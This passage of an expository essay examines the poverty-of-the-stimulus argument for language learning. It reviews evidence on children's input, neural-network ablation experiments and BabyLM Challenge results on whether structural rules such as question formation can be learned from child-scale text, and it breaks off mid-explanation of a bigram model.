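Frank's 2026 paper examines that difference for vocabulary. It uses parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, who were between 8 and 36 months old. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears the word. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

where κ measures how the value of experience changes. If κ is 1, every hearing adds the same amount, and the odds rise by a third between 18 and 24 months, in step with the speech the child has heard. Frank's estimates of κ lay between 10.6 and 13.3. Even the lowest implies that the odds rise about 21-fold in those six months, so the same word heard later teaches the child far more.

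Frank then trained GPT-2 models on between half a million and 24 million words of transcribed conversation, and the models' κ values for individual words clustered around 1. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the error that training could still remove, regardless of how much text the model had already been trained on.

Older children could be better learners because their memory and processing speed mature and because they use the words and grammar they already know to interpret new sentences. Frank doubts that the order of the input explains the acceleration, since ordering text from easy to hard does not help networks, and parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level. In 2023 he proposed other reasons for children's efficiency, including that they connect speech with what they see and touch and that people respond to them when they speak. He also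 suggested that evolution gives infants a head start, such as a basic grasp of objects and agents.

None of these explanations requires a language-specific bias. Frank's evidence for acceleration is about which words children say, and nativists agree that children learn words from what they hear, so an efficiency gap in vocabulary is consistent with both sides' views of grammar. The evidence for the gap also comes from a statistical model of parents' reports, not from an experiment that changed what children heard.

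## What a child's input contains and what it lacks

Chomsky and the linguists who followed him made three complaints about the quality of children's input: speech is full of errors, nobody tells children which sentences are ungrammatical, and the sentences that would show which of two rules is correct are rare or missing. Researchers have since checked these claims against recordings and found more support for some than for others.

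### Errors and fragments

Chomsky's phrase "degenerate quality" describes conversation between adults much better than speech to small children. Elissa Newport, Henry Gleitman and Lila Gleitman (1977) recorded fifteen mothers talking to their young daughters and found one garbled utterance in 1,500. If adults garble questions that contradict the linear rule just as rarely, hearing one such question would change the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of the rule to 150 to 1 against it.

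Well-formed speech can still be uninformative, though. Much speech to children consists of phrases like "On the table", which teach little about questions. Adults also drop verb endings, as in "Baby want a drink?". Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* that such forms make agreement harder to learn. Children who mostly overhear adults get untidier speech.

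Pearl (2021) points out in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* that errors also cause a different problem from the one in Chomsky's argument. Suppose a child is learning that "what" goes to the front of an English question, and a visitor who learned English late says "This penguin did what?" as an ordinary question. A child who trusted the visitor would reject the correct rule. Poverty of the stimulus, by contrast, leaves the correct rule as one of several possibilities. Noisy input can still be rich enough to learn from, and children cope with noise in hearing and vision too.

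### Negative evidence

Pearl classifies evidence in two ways. Positive evidence shows that a form is grammatical, and negative evidence shows that it isn't. Direct evidence bears on the rule itself, while indirect evidence helps only if the child draws an inference from it. For the question rule, the four combinations look like this:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Is the man who is tall in the room?" | An adult says, "You can't say 'Is the man who tall is in the room?'" |
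| Indirect | Statements in which "the man who is tall" behaves as one phrase | An adult rewords the child's faulty question, or the child notices that nobody uses that form |

Children get little direct negative evidence, meaning information that a sentence is ungrammatical. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) studied transcripts of three American children and found that parents approved or disapproved of what a child said mostly according to whether it was true. When one of the children, Eve, said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered, "That's right." A parent objected to the grammatical sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse.

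Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) replied that parents correct children less obviously, by rewording what they say. In Pearl's example, a child says "I saw this penguin did what" and the adult answers, "Right, you saw what this penguin did." Chouinard and Clark followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reworded utterances with errors significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. The children were evidently listening, since they often repeated or acknowledged the new version and objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

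It is less clear whether a child can learn grammar from an adult's rewording of a faulty sentence. James Morgan and colleagues (1995) argued that the child might take the adult's version as another way of saying the same thing. Gary Marcus (1993) calculated that a child would have to repeat a faulty sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure it was ungrammatical, because parents also repeat many correct sentences. His calculation treats the adult's reply only as a signal of right or wrong, but a rewording also supplies the correct form and shows where the error was, so it gives the child more information than he allowed. However, parents differ in how often they reword, and every child still learns the grammar.

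Whether adults' rewordings correct children's errors hardly matters for the question rule, since an adult can reword only what a child has said. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) prompted children between three and five to ask questions about, for instance, a boy who was watching Mickey Mouse. The children never produced the error that the linear rule predicts, so corrections can't explain why they avoid it.

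A child could still infer that a form is ungrammatical from never hearing it. Horning's proof relied on this inference, and Lasnik and Lidz (2016) discuss it as a form of Bayesian reasoning. The inference is stronger the more often speakers would use the form if it were grammatical. A child who hears 30 million words, at 5 words per utterance, hears 6 million utterances. If speakers would use a form once in 10,000 utterances, the child should hear it about 600 times, so never hearing it is overwhelming evidence that it is ungrammatical. If they would use it once in 10 million utterances, the child may well never hear it even if it is grammatical.

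Questions like "Is the man who is tall in the room?" are so rare in speech to children that a child who treated every unheard question as ungrammatical would reject the correct form along with the incorrect one.

### The dispute over decisive sentences

Pullum and Scholz tried to show that decisive questions are common enough to learn from. They searched the *Wall Street Journal* and found sentences such as "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", where the linear rule would give "\*Am what I doing is in the shareholders' best interest?" They also included questions beginning with words like "where", because an auxiliary moves in those too. In one transcript of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina, they found "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" and two more like it.

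They estimated that at least 1 percent of questions are decisive. Even a child in Hart and Risley's poorest group would hear about 10 million words by age three, or 2.5 million utterances at 4 words each. About 30 percent of those utterances would be questions, so the child would hear 750,000 questions, 7,500 of them decisive. If the 1 percent estimate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750 decisive questions.

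The estimate came largely from newspapers and plays. Pullum and Scholz expected the mix of constructions to be fairly stable across kinds of text, but they reported that phrases like "the man arrested yesterday" occur about 31 times per 10,000 words in journalism and once per 10,000 words in conversation.

Legate and Yang answered by counting the decisive sentences in all the transcribed speech to Nina and to Adam, one of the children Brown studied. They noted that Pullum and Scholz had taken their examples from the one transcript, out of 56, that had the most decisive sentences.

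| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions among them | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Decisive yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive questions with "where", "what" and so on | 14 | 4 |
| Decisive share of questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Decisive share of all sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

Even the count of 18 may be too high. Five of them, including "What's that you're drawing?", allow an analysis in which "what" is the subject and nothing has moved. A child who hears "where's" as a single word would learn nothing about auxiliaries from several of the others.

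For comparison, Legate and Yang chose the rule that English, unlike Italian, requires a subject. English-speaking children often leave out subjects, as in "Want juice", until they are about three, by which time they must have learned the rule. On a common analysis, the evidence comes from sentences like "There is a cat outside", in which "there" has no meaning and only fills the subject position. Such sentences made up 140 of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2 percent. Dutch and German children master a rule about verb position at a similar age, and the evidence for that rule also appears in about 1.2 percent of sentences. French children learn where the verb goes relative to "not" by eighteen months, from evidence in about 7 percent of sentences.

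If children learn both rules from examples, and at the same age, the examples should be about equally frequent. Legate and Yang found that decisive questions in Nina's input were 40 times rarer than the benchmark of 1.2 percent of all sentences. The percentages they printed beside this comparison are shares of questions, but decisive questions make up 0.030 percent of all sentences in Nina's input, which does give a factor of 40.

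The comparison is ingenious, but it assumes that frequency predicts when children learn a rule, and Legate and Yang themselves give reasons to doubt that. They point out that nearly every English sentence a child hears has a subject, yet children drop subjects until three. They attribute the delay to innate knowledge that singles out some sentences as relevant. An empiricist who rejects that explanation has no reason to accept sentences with "there" as the benchmark. The ages may not match either, since Yang and colleagues say that children apply the structural rule consistently from about four years and seven months, well over a year after they stop dropping subjects.

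Even percentages this small can matter because children hear a great many utterances. The next table applies each rate to the 6 million utterances in 30 million words.

| Source of the rate | Share of utterances | Number in 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "there" (Legate and Yang's benchmark) | 1.2% | 72,000 |
| Pullum and Scholz, 1 percent of questions | 0.3% | 18,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.22% | 13,200 |
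| A round figure for comparison | 0.1% | 6,000 |
| Speech to Nina | 0.030% | 1,800 |
| Speech to Adam | 0.020% | 1,200 |

A child who heard only 6 million words, the lowest estimate in the previous section, would meet about 240 decisive questions at Adam's rate. Children may also hear decisive yes/no questions even though the transcripts contain none. The two sets of transcripts contain 66,871 adult sentences, about 1 percent of what a child hears. If one sentence in 22,000 were a decisive yes/no question, a sample of that size would contain none about 5 percent of the time, but the child would hear about 270 by age five.

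So the claim that a person might never hear such a sentence is wrong for questions in general, and probably wrong even for yes/no questions. The remaining disagreement is about how many a child needs to hear. One or two would be enough for a learner choosing between only two rules, but Legate and Yang object, as Lasnik and Uriagereka did, that a learner without innate knowledge must rule out many more.

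Children hear less evidence for other rules. Yang and colleagues put the share of decisive sentences for reflexives, such as "The boy said the girl likes herself", at 0.067 percent, and they found none for "wanna". English speakers can turn "When do you want to laugh?" into "When do you wanna laugh?", but they can't turn "Who do you want to laugh?" into "\*Who do you wanna laugh?" The child must learn that this last form is impossible, which no number of grammatical sentences can show directly.

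### Why counts can mislead

Counting the sentences in a transcript can overstate the evidence a child has, because the child may not have understood them all. Pearl notes that a child whose memory can't yet handle a clause within a clause learns nothing from sentences that contain one. Nina was about two when she heard the question about the dolly. If she understood it as "Where's dolly?", she learned nothing from it about which auxiliary moves.

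A count of decisive sentences can also understate the evidence, because a child might learn the rule from other sentences. Lewis and Elman (2001), in *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested this with a simple recurrent network, a forerunner of the LSTM. They generated artificial sentences whose types occurred in roughly the proportions found in speech to twelve English children. Some contained relative clauses, such as "who is smiling", but never inside the subject of a question, so the training data contained no decisive sentences. The network was trained on three sets of 50,000 examples, ten times each, and the phrases became more complex from one set to the next.

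The network then predicted the words of "Is the boy who is smoking crazy?" fairly well, but made large errors at several words of "\*Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" Its training data had included phrases like "the boy who is smiling" in other positions in sentences, and it treated them as interchangeable with simpler phrases like "Mummy". It also predicted an adjective after "smoking" in the correct question, although that sequence of word types never occurred in training, which suggests it had learned more than that "is" follows "who".

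Lewis and Elman also noticed that adults ask children questions like "Is Mummy beautiful?" or "Is that nice?" far more often than questions like "Is the boy crazy?" The rarity of the second kind helped the network. After "Is the boy", a network that has learned the pattern gives some probability to "who". Training on questions like "Is the boy crazy?" would have treated that prediction as an error and made the network less likely to repeat it.

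Lewis and Elman's sentences were artificial and their relative clauses all had one form, so the experiment shows only that such learning is possible. Researchers have since removed decisive sentences from natural text comparable in amount to what a child hears. Lewis and Elman's result already undermines any argument that infers innate knowledge directly from a low count of decisive sentences, because the count covers only one of the four kinds of evidence.

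### Is speech to children good training text?

If adults adapted their speech to what children need, a learner might get as much from a small amount of it as from far more ordinary text. Philip Huebner and colleagues (2021) seemed to have found this. They trained BabyBERTa, a small transformer that learns by guessing hidden words in a sentence, on about 5 million words of speech to children. On Zorro, a set of minimal pairs built from words young children hear, it did about as well as RoBERTa, a much larger model of the same type trained on 30 billion words of adult text.

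Comparisons with equal amounts of text have been less favorable to child-directed speech. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch on about 29 million words from each of five sources. They report the percentage of Zorro pairs each model passed.

| Training text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
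| CHILDES conversations with children | 78.3 | 58.4 |
| Conversations with children invented by GPT-4 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 60.8 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| A mixture of speech, stories and Wikipedia | 82.9 | 59.4 |

As training data, real speech to children came last for RoBERTa and was level with Wikipedia for GPT-2. It also did worst on a test of how closely the networks' ratings of similarity in word meaning matched people's. This may be partly because the transcripts contain hesitations and transcription errors, and because about 90 percent of the material came from conversations with children aged two to five.

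Feng and colleagues also asked whether it helps that adults' speech grows more complex as a child gets older. GPT-2 scored 75.6 when trained on the conversations in order of the child's age, 77.6 in reverse order and 76.9 in random order, differences too small to mean much. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the scores slightly. They take the results to support the view that children learn efficiently because of how they learn rather than because their data are better.

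Padovani and colleagues extended the comparison to French and German, using smaller samples of 2 to 4 million words. Their GPT-2-style models scored higher on Zorro when trained on English speech to children than on Wikipedia, 76 percent against 69. Much of that lead came from pairs involving questions, which make up about 40 percent of the English sample. The Wikipedia models did better on subject-verb agreement in all three languages. They kept their lead on new test sentences that balanced common and rare words from each source. Even with words chosen to suit speech to children, they led by 72 percent to 63 in English, 86 to 78 in French and 83 to 73 in German.

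One proposed explanation is that speech to children is so repetitive that a network can get further by memorizing, which makes it less likely to form a general rule. In English speech to children, only about 28 of every 100 three-word sequences are distinct, against 68 in Wikipedia. A test of this explanation was inconclusive. Networks that relied less on word frequency tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only −0.34 and could be due to chance.

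An empiricist therefore can't assume that adults' way of talking to children makes up for the small number of decisive sentences. A 2024 review by Vera Kempe and colleagues, cited by Padovani and colleagues, found that evidence of a benefit to children is also scarce and confined to a few areas, such as intonation. The networks received no speech and no replies, so these experiments can't measure what children gain from conversation. Average scores also don't show which rules a network tends to follow, and some researchers have found that simple text makes networks more likely to follow structural rules.

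Wikipedia also differs from speech to children in being written, so *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) proposes adult conversation as a fairer comparison. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) included such conversation in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, a study of how networks learn the meanings of verbs. They removed either the sentence structure or the information about which words occur together, then trained networks on what was left. Removing sentence structure hurt learning from every source, but significantly less for speech, whether to children or between adults, than for writing. The advantage earlier researchers credited to child-directed speech may therefore belong to conversation in general, including conversation that children only overhear.

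## How a neural network can test the argument

For decades, linguists mostly relied on intuition to decide whether children could learn a rule from ordinary speech. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that these intuitions may be unreliable, because it is hard to predict which parts of a language will help a learner acquire a given rule. Few people would have guessed, for example, that the rarity of questions like "Is the boy crazy?" helped Lewis and Elman's network.

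Researchers can train a neural network to test, rather than guess, whether a grammatical rule can be learned from children's input. They choose a network without language-specific bias, train it on about as much language as a child hears, and test it on sentences where the correct rule and a rival rule give different results. If the network favours the correct rule, the input and a general-purpose bias were enough for that network, though they might not be enough for a child.

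### Removing the supposedly crucial sentences

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, recommend ablation, in which researchers remove something a learner supposedly needs and see whether it still learns. They recall the story that the emperor Frederick II had children raised without hearing any language to find out which one they would speak. Researchers can ethically run this kind of experiment on a network, though not on a child.

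To test whether a learner needs decisive questions, a researcher deletes them from a child-scale corpus, adds other text to keep the size the same, and trains one network on the result and another on the intact corpus. If both networks pass the test, the deleted sentences were unnecessary for this kind of learner. If only the network trained on the intact corpus passes, they were necessary, or something deleted along with them was. The researcher has to search the corpus thoroughly, because yes/no questions are not the only ones that count against the linear rule. "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" does too.

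Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) used the design on phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Networks trained without any such phrases still assigned them higher probabilities than scrambled versions, apparently because they had learned from more common, related phrases such as "a few days". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the study as a good case of this reasoning.

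### When success counts as proof

Warstadt and Bowman describe a learning situation by the learner's inductive bias and its environment. An advantage is anything in either that makes learning the rule more likely. If a network learns the rule without a certain advantage, then the rule can be learned without that advantage. This result carries over to children if the network has no other substantial advantage over them.

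Present-day networks have some advantages over children. They often get more words than a child hears, and much of their text is edited, with punctuation and spaces between words. They also have a large and exact working memory. But children can see and touch what people talk about, hear intonation, and take part in conversation.

These differences don't always weaken the experiment. Suppose someone claims that children need to hear an irregular plural such as "geese" at least 50 times to learn that it is plural. A researcher trains a network on a corpus in which each such noun appears fewer than 50 times, but which also contains far more agreement errors than real speech. If the network learns the plurals anyway, the errors make the result stronger, because real speech would have been easier to learn from. If it fails, the researcher can't tell whether the missing examples or the errors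 caused the failure.

A network may have general-purpose biases and still qualify, provided they are no stronger than a child's. Warstadt and Bowman define the strength of a learner's innate advantage as the total probability of the environments in which it ends up with an acceptable grammar:

A(L) = sum of P(e) over every environment e from which learner L acquires an acceptable grammar

If four environments are equally likely and a learner succeeds in three of them, its advantage is 0.75. The definition makes the condition precise, but nobody can apply it to children, because that would require knowing what they would learn from many different kinds of input. Researchers who already knew that would have little need for the network.

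Under this definition, a learner that can represent only a few rules has a greater advantage than one that can represent many, if the correct rule is among the few. Amy Perfors and colleagues (2011), for example, built a program that chose among a few types of grammar, some of them based on nested phrases. Warstadt and Bowman note that this gave English-like grammars a relatively high starting probability. The program's success is therefore weaker evidence about whether innate knowledge is needed than the same success by a transformer would be.

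Even a perfect result from a neural network would show only that children could manage without a certain bias. They might still be born with it, since evolution could well have built in something learnable because knowing it from birth gives a child a head start.

### Why failure is harder to interpret

In principle, a network's success carries over to children if the network is worse off than a child, and its failure carries over if the network is better off. In practice, it is much easier to make a network worse off, because researchers can shorten its training text but cannot give it five years of family life. Warstadt and Bowman therefore expect such experiments to be better at refuting nativist claims than at confirming them.

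This reasoning assumes that anything a child has and a network lacks can only help the child. Dupre doubts this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because information helps only a learner that can process it, and a child who must also take in the scene has more hypotheses to choose among. Success by a network that reads only text is still good evidence that the words contain enough information, but it doesn't follow that a two-year-old can extract it.

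When a network fails to learn a rule, the input may be too poor or the network may be a weak learner. Researchers can test which by adding many examples of the missing sentence type to the training text and training the network again. If it now passes, it was able to learn the rule, and the ordinary text gave it too little evidence. Lan and colleagues did this with sentences containing two linked gaps, and one of their networks improved considerably. They tentatively took this as support for the poverty of the stimulus.

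| Ordinary child-scale text | Altered text | Conclusion about this network |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the sentences removed | It does not need those sentences |
| Passes | Fails with the sentences removed | It needs them, or something removed with them |
| Fails | Passes with examples added | It can learn the rule, but the ordinary text held too little evidence for it |
| Fails | Fails with examples added | The network or the test may be at fault |

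The result in the third row does not prove nativism, because another general-purpose learner might learn more from the same text. The network might also have memorized the added pattern without connecting it to the rest of the grammar. A fair test of enrichment therefore uses new words and sentence structures somewhat different from those in the added examples.

Warstadt and Bowman suggest another kind of enrichment, giving a network that failed to learn the rule some of what children have, such as images or a partner to talk to. If it then learned the rule from the same words, its earlier failure would not have been evidence for language-specific bias.

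### Networks as stand-ins for a better learner

Few researchers think that children learn the way a transformer does. Steven Piantadosi has argued that large language models are the best available theory of human language, but others, more modestly, treat a network as a stand-in for a more childlike general-purpose learner that nobody has yet built. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this the Proxy View in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*.

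A linguist might propose that children have a general-purpose bias rather than a language-specific one. Nobody can work out by hand what such a learner would learn from five years of speech, but researchers can train a neural network, which also lacks language-specific bias. If the network learns a grammatical rule from child-scale text, then the text probably holds enough information for the proposed learner too. The network's other defects don't matter, and even a good approximation of the rule would suggest that the evidence is there.

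Ziv and colleagues describe this argument but find little support for it. They say nobody has described the better learner in enough detail to judge whether a network is a good stand-in for it. They also tested eight networks on parasitic gaps and two other difficult patterns. The networks' training text ranged from 8.6 million to about 9 trillion tokens, and only the largest network, a version of Meta's LLaMA, usually favoured the grammatical sentence.

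They are right that such results don't support the Proxy View, but the results aren't strong evidence against it either, because the proposed learner is supposed to be better than a network. A student's success on an exam suggests that a better student would pass too, but a failure is much weaker evidence about how the better student would do. The proposed learner would also fail if it shared the cause of the network's failure, but nobody can check that without a description of the learner.

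### What a minimal pair measures

All these experiments need a way to find out what the network knows, and they usually compare the probabilities it assigns to sentences. But probability is an imperfect guide to grammaticality. Ziv and colleagues give the example "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". It follows the rules of English, since the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died, but hardly anyone would say it. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" breaks a rule, yet people say such things quite often. A minimal pair reduces this problem by matching the words and the message, but it still shows only which sentence is more likely, not whether either is grammatical.

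A network usually passes a comparison if it gives the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, however small the difference. Where "are" is correct, a network that gives "are" a probability of 0.0101 and "is" a probability of 0.0100 passes, just as it would if "are" were a hundred times as likely as "is". Ziv and colleagues call this criterion "extremely lenient". A stricter test, used in a collection called SyntaxGym, requires the network to get several comparisons right on a set of related sentences. If its errors were independent, a network that gets 90 percent of single comparisons right would pass only about 73 percent of sets with three comparisons. Guessing would pass one such set in eight.

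The right criterion depends on the claim. A network that fails a lenient test has not learned the rule, so nativists can fairly use lenient scoring to show failure. Empiricists who want to claim success need strict scoring.

Networks can also pass a test of grammar without knowing the grammar. One of BLiMP's pairs is "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "\*Rachelle had bought that chairs". A program that only counts pairs of adjacent words will choose correctly, because "that chair" is much more common than "that chairs". Jordan Kodner and Nitish Gupta (2020) repeated a published test that seemed to reveal knowledge of sentence structure, and an n-gram model and an LSTM trained on scrambled text both reproduced the positive results. Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023) found that simple baseline models could easily match networks trained on child-scale data on benchmarks that, like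 BLiMP, fill fixed sentence templates with different words.

A researcher can guard against this by scoring a simple model on the same pairs. Only the network's lead over that model is evidence that the network has learned more than which words tend to occur together.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Most child-scale networks now come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023. Entrants could use 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track.

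The larger limit of 100 million words comes from the estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years that makes 24 to 84 million, which the organizers rounded up. Chomsky's argument concerns rules that children know by about five, when they have heard 10 to 35 million words by the same estimate. The small track is at the bottom of that range, and the large track has about three times as much text as the top. A model's success with 100 million words therefore does not show whether a five-year-old has heard enough to learn the rules.

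Film and television subtitles made up nearly a third of the first corpus, and the rest included Wikipedia, books and recorded conversation. Only about 4 million of its 98 million words came from CHILDES. By 2026, the CHILDES share had grown to 28 million of 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

The winning entries changed how the network learns. Most of them are masked models, which learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Researchers score a sentence with such a model by hiding each word in turn and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words.

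- In 2023 ELC-BERT won both tracks. Each of its layers, the successive stages of calculation, could draw on all earlier layers in adjustable proportions.
- In 2024 there were 18 models in the Strict track and 32 in the smaller one, as *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports. GPT-BERT won both by learning to predict the next word as well as hidden ones.
- In 2025 the organizers gave separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to human behaviour. The prize for language tasks in the small track went to AMLM-Hard-Decay, which hid difficult words more often than easy ones. In the Strict track it went to Simple Diffusion, which learned to restore text with varying amounts hidden.

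Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) collected the BLiMP scores, shown here as percentages, in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, which only predicts the next word | 66 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, 2025 | 71 | – |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 | – | 77 |

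Their appendix gives a score of 71 for GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words, but their main text gives 81 and calls it the best scorer, which it would not be if 71 were correct.

Scores fell in 2025, probably in part because of a new limit on rereading. The first two rounds let networks reread their text without limit, and in 2024 the entries that did more computation tended to score higher. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain that they set the limit because a child is unlikely to hear the same text dozens or hundreds of times. They capped total reading at 100 million words in the small track and a billion in the Strict track, or about ten passes through the text. GPT-BERT, retrained under the cap as a baseline, still beat the Strict winner on the combined language tasks, by 63.0 to 58.4.

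Entrants in the competition have also tried the enrichment that Warstadt and Bowman hoped for, with discouraging results. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained with images beat the organizers' baselines, and that no entry trained with feedback from a larger model beat those in the Strict track. The methods may have been crude, since captioned photographs are a poor substitute for being in a room where people are talking.

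The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for training on English, Dutch and Chinese together and removed much offensive material from the corpus. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), written in September, reports that the round's best score so far in any of the three languages was 80.75 percent, on English BLiMP.

### Why a high average is not an answer

GPT-BERT's score of 86 percent looks close to the 89 percent for individual people. Bazin and colleagues suggest that 96 percent, the score for people's combined judgments, may be the fairer comparison. Each person judged only 335 pairs, while a network judges 67,000.

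The larger problem is that an average can hide failure on particular constructions. Eight of BLiMP's 67 pair types concern islands, the phrases that may not contain a gap. A network that scored 90 percent on the other 59 types and guessed on these eight would average 85 percent, the same as ELC-BERT. Scores by category show how uneven the learning is. Warstadt and Bowman report that transformers trained on 100 million words came within two points of human accuracy in at most two of BLiMP's twelve categories, and those trained on 10 million words did so in one.

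BLiMP also contains few of the cases the dispute is about. None of its categories covers yes/no questions, and many of its pairs test patterns such as agreement, which children can find evidence for in nearly every sentence they hear. Both sides expect a general-purpose learner to learn these patterns. The competition as a whole gives grammar even less weight. Its official tasks for 2026, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), include reading comprehension, world knowledge and predicting how long people look at each word.

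The competition also doesn't control what the networks are trained on. Entrants may replace the official corpus, and GPT-BERT's creators trained it on equal parts BabyLM text, educational web pages, and a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10 percent of this mixture was child-directed speech. Nobody removed the decisive sentences from it, so a correct answer can't show that the network learned without them.

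A network can score well on BLiMP and still show no preference for structural rules. In 2023 the organizers also had networks learn to label sentences from examples that fitted both a structural rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a superficial one, such as "'the' comes before 'a'". The organizers then tested each network on new sentences to see which rule it had adopted, with scores from −1 (always the superficial rule) to 1 (always the structural rule). After training on 10 million words, ELC-BERT scored 80 percent on BLiMP but −0.01 on this task. After 100 million words it scored 0.10 on this task.

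Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that language-specific bias is necessary. A test of the argument has to examine one rule at a time, using training text that contains a known amount of evidence for that rule.

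## Yes/no questions: does the network learn a structural rule?

In a yes/no question, English moves the main clause's auxiliary in front of the subject, which linguists call subject-auxiliary inversion. "The boy who is smiling is hungry" becomes "Is the boy who is smiling hungry?" The linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, would give "\*Is the boy who smiling is hungry?"

Both questions begin with "Is", so only the later words show which auxiliary moved. If the two auxiliaries differ, the first word is enough to tell. The structural rule turns "The boy who has talked can read" into "Can the boy who has talked read?", while the linear rule produces "\*Has the boy who talked can read?" Researchers often test networks on statements like this one because the first word shows which auxiliary the network chose, even if the network garbles the rest of the question.

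### How children ask these questions

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, had children talk to a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt. An experimenter would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The child asked the question, and Jabba answered yes or no about a picture. The words after "if" are in statement order, so the child had to do the inversion unaided. Thirty children aged 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months took part, and the experimenters tried to get six such questions from each.

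| | Younger half (average age 4 years 3 months) | Older half (5 years 3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 81 | 87 |
| Correct | 31 (38%) | 70 (80%) |
| Extra auxiliary | 30 | 9 |
| Restarted question | 10 | 5 |
| Other errors | 10 | 3 |
| Error predicted by the linear rule | 0 | 0 |

A typical question with an extra auxiliary was "\*Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In a restarted question, the child began correctly and then started again, as in "\*Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" No child asked anything like "\*Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The children did not seem to be moving the last auxiliary either. That rule would give the wrong question for "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking", but 26 of 28 answers to that item were grammatical.

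The extra auxiliaries are harder to interpret. A child who says "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" might have copied the first "is" from the relative clause, which would be a version of the linear rule. The child might instead have put "is" at the front as a question marker and then repeated the experimenter's words. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment to find the source of these errors, and concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules".

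Crain and Nakayama also reported a rival explanation that the psychologist Steven Pinker had suggested to them. Relative clauses usually carry background information that the listener already has. A child who avoided taking words out of background information would ask the same questions without any rule about clauses, and this avoidance might come from how conversation works rather than from grammar. A sentence like "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball" would separate the two explanations, because it does not assume that the listener already knows of particular tall boys. Crain and Nakayama expected children to pass that test but had not run it.

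In *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) prompted children in two further studies, and the children occasionally made the error the linear rule predicts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if children made the error in 1.8 percent of their questions, 168 questions would contain none about 5 percent of the time. The extra auxiliaries in the newer studies also reflected which words tend to occur together in children's input. Ambridge and colleagues concluded that the data do not support an innate principle of structure dependence.

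Occasional errors count against the hard bias Chomsky proposed, which excludes linear rules altogether, but are compatible with a soft bias that makes such rules unlikely. Neither set of studies shows where the bias comes from, because a four-year-old has already heard millions of words. The modelling work tries to find out whether the bias could have come from those words.

### What word pairs can and can't explain

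An early result suggested that the problem was easy. Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, counted pairs of adjacent words in 10,705 utterances that adults had spoken to children between 13 and 21 months old. None of the utterances was a question with a relative clause inside its subject. A model that used only these counts still chose the grammatical sentence in 96 of 100 pairs such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "\*Is the lady who there is eating?"

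Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment on 9,643 utterances from the same recordings. Their model chose correctly in 87 of 100 pairs, and they traced how it did so. It estimated the probability of each word from the word before it:

P(word 2 | word 1) = ½ × (share of word 1's occurrences followed by word 2) + ½ × (overall frequency of word 2)

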